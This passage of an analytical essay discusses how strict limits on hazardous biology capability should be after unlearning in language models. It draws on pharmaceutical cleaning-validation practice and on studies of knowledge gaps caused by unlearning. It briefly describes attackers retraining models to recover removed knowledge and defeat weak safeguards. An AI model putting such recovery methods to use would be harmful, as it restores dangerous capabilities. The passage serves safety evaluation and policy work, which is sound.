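The smaller margin depends on the errors being independent. That assumption is reasonable for residue on factory equipment but doubtful for models. An attacker who finds a better way to retrain a model exploits both weak elicitation and a weak safeguard, and can also look for the topic where removal worked least well. Worst cases will therefore tend to occur together, which makes a margin closer to 1,000 easier to defend.

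The case for a wide margin is strongest for open-weight models. Under the Code of Practice, a company that finds a model's risks are no longer acceptable should restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but the company can't do this for copies that other people have downloaded. A company that keeps its weights private can start with a narrower margin and tighten its safeguards when someone discovers a new attack.

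A more demanding kind of precaution requires a developer to treat a model as dangerous unless tests can rule the danger out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached its danger threshold for weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. The Code of Practice also recognizes the precautionary principle where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment, and it lets a company go ahead only after determining that the risks are acceptable.

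Under a precautionary rule, an ambiguous result in a test for removed knowledge would count as a failure. The developer would then have to keep the safeguards it would have used without the removal, such as monitoring or restricted access. But as the arithmetic of detection showed, no test can rule out a capability completely, so a precautionary rule still needs a number for the smallest capability that the tests must be able to exclude.

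### What strictness costs

Stricter removal can damage the model, whereas extra cleaning in a factory takes time and solvent but does not harm the next product. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the strict filter removed hardly more of the model's biology knowledge than the weak one but did far more damage to its knowledge of neighboring subjects.

Unlearning can do damage that the usual benchmarks miss. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested four methods. For RMU, they used the model its developers had published. For the other three, they trained models until a classifier found no harmful answers left on the forget set, the strictest pass mark that test allows.

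The researchers wrote their first set of questions around words from the hazardous text. If the text described mixing chemicals for a bomb, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. For the second set, they trained another language model to find questions on any subject that the unlearned model would answer badly. They gave the highest reward when a valid question produced gibberish, and kept only the questions that earned that reward. They then removed any question from either set that the forget set could help answer.

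A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In the results that Ko and colleagues highlight, 75.2% of the questions in the first set and 98.7% of those in the second received the lowest grade, which usually meant that the answer was incomplete or unintelligible. The 98.7% shows that a determined search can find many failures, some far from the removed subject, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see one, because the search selected questions that made the model fail. The 75.2% is more worrying, since the researchers wrote those questions without reference to any particular unlearned model. But they built these questions around the vocabulary of the forget set. Three of the methods also used only 50 harmful examples, so a larger and more careful removal might do less damage.

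Earlier studies of these methods had reported little loss on standard benchmarks such as MMLU. A developer who relied on a minimum MMLU score to protect a model's usefulness could therefore accept a model with serious gaps. The rule by Xu and colleagues, which also limits changes in unrelated behavior, would work better, but only if evaluators looked for the gaps that each method creates. Ko and colleagues therefore recommend generating new questions for each unlearned model.

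They also tried to repair the damage in two ways. They retrained the model on the harmless knowledge it had lost, and, separately, they added that knowledge to the retain set, repeated the unlearning, and searched for new gaps. In both cases, restoring good answers conflicted with keeping the harmful content out, and new gaps appeared as old ones closed. A developer may therefore be unable to meet a very strict limit while preserving all of the model's knowledge of neighboring science.

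Too strict a limit can make things less safe. Walsh and colleagues describe how drug makers used to set limits for traces of detergent by dividing the dose that kills half of the test animals by very large factors. The resulting limits were so low that some companies stopped using detergents. Walsh and colleagues think this made cleaning less efficient and may sometimes have left more drug residue behind. If no removal method can meet a limit on hazardous capability, developers could similarly give up on removal and rely on refusals alone.

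The Code of Practice says that a company's effort to assess and reduce a risk should be proportionate to the risk, and it encourages methods that reduce biological danger "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". How much loss is undue depends partly on who needs the knowledge. A research assistant for a vaccine laboratory needs advanced virology, which a general chatbot can probably do without.

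### When the limit follows the test

Without harm data, the limit can be set at the smallest amount of capability the best test can detect. This rule is simple, but how much capability it allows depends on the test, even though it seems to allow none. The table shows the score that would count as a detection on biology tests of three sizes, assuming that a model with no hazardous capability would score 25% and using the chemists' 5% false-alarm rate.

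| Number of questions | Score that counts as a detection |
|---|---|
| 122 | 31.4% |
| 868 | 27.4% |
| 8,680 | 25.8% |

A model that scored 27% on all three tests would pass the first two and fail the third, although the model and the danger were the same each time. The rule also encourages weak testing, because a developer can make passing easier by choosing the smallest benchmark. With a fixed limit, by contrast, a less precise test makes passing harder if evaluators require proof that the model is below the limit.

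Drug plants have long had one limit tied to detection. Equipment must look clean, even if the calculated limit would allow visible residue. This rule is easy to enforce, and eyesight doesn't improve from year to year as laboratory instruments do. Regulators don't let it replace the health-based limit, which determines whether inspection by eye is sensitive enough. A plant can rely on inspection by eye instead of chemical tests only if it can show that residue becomes visible well before it reaches the health-based limit. *Cross-contamination control and Health Based Exposure Limits (HBEL) Q&As* (2018), from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, calls for a safety factor between the smallest visible amount and that limit, because residue is easier to see in a laboratory than in a badly lit corner of a machine.

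For models, it matters why a test has improved. A benchmark with ten times as many questions can detect a smaller amount of knowledge, but it doesn't help attackers or make any model more dangerous, just as a better laboratory instrument doesn't change a patient's sensitivity to a drug. A better method of elicitation is different, because attackers may be able to use it too. If a new way of retraining recovers knowledge that older methods missed, the model was more dangerous than its developer believed, and a limit that tightens in response reflects that risk. The Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so its tests should become harder to pass as methods improve, even if a company never changes its tiers.

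A very sensitive test can still be useful as an alarm, like a drug plant's alert limit. A small but detectable rise in a model's score could prompt a search for the topic or missed documents behind it, without counting as a failed removal. A drug plant can investigate an alert without treating it as a failure because it can also compare the result with a health-based limit. Nobody yet has the harm data needed to set such a limit for hazardous biology.
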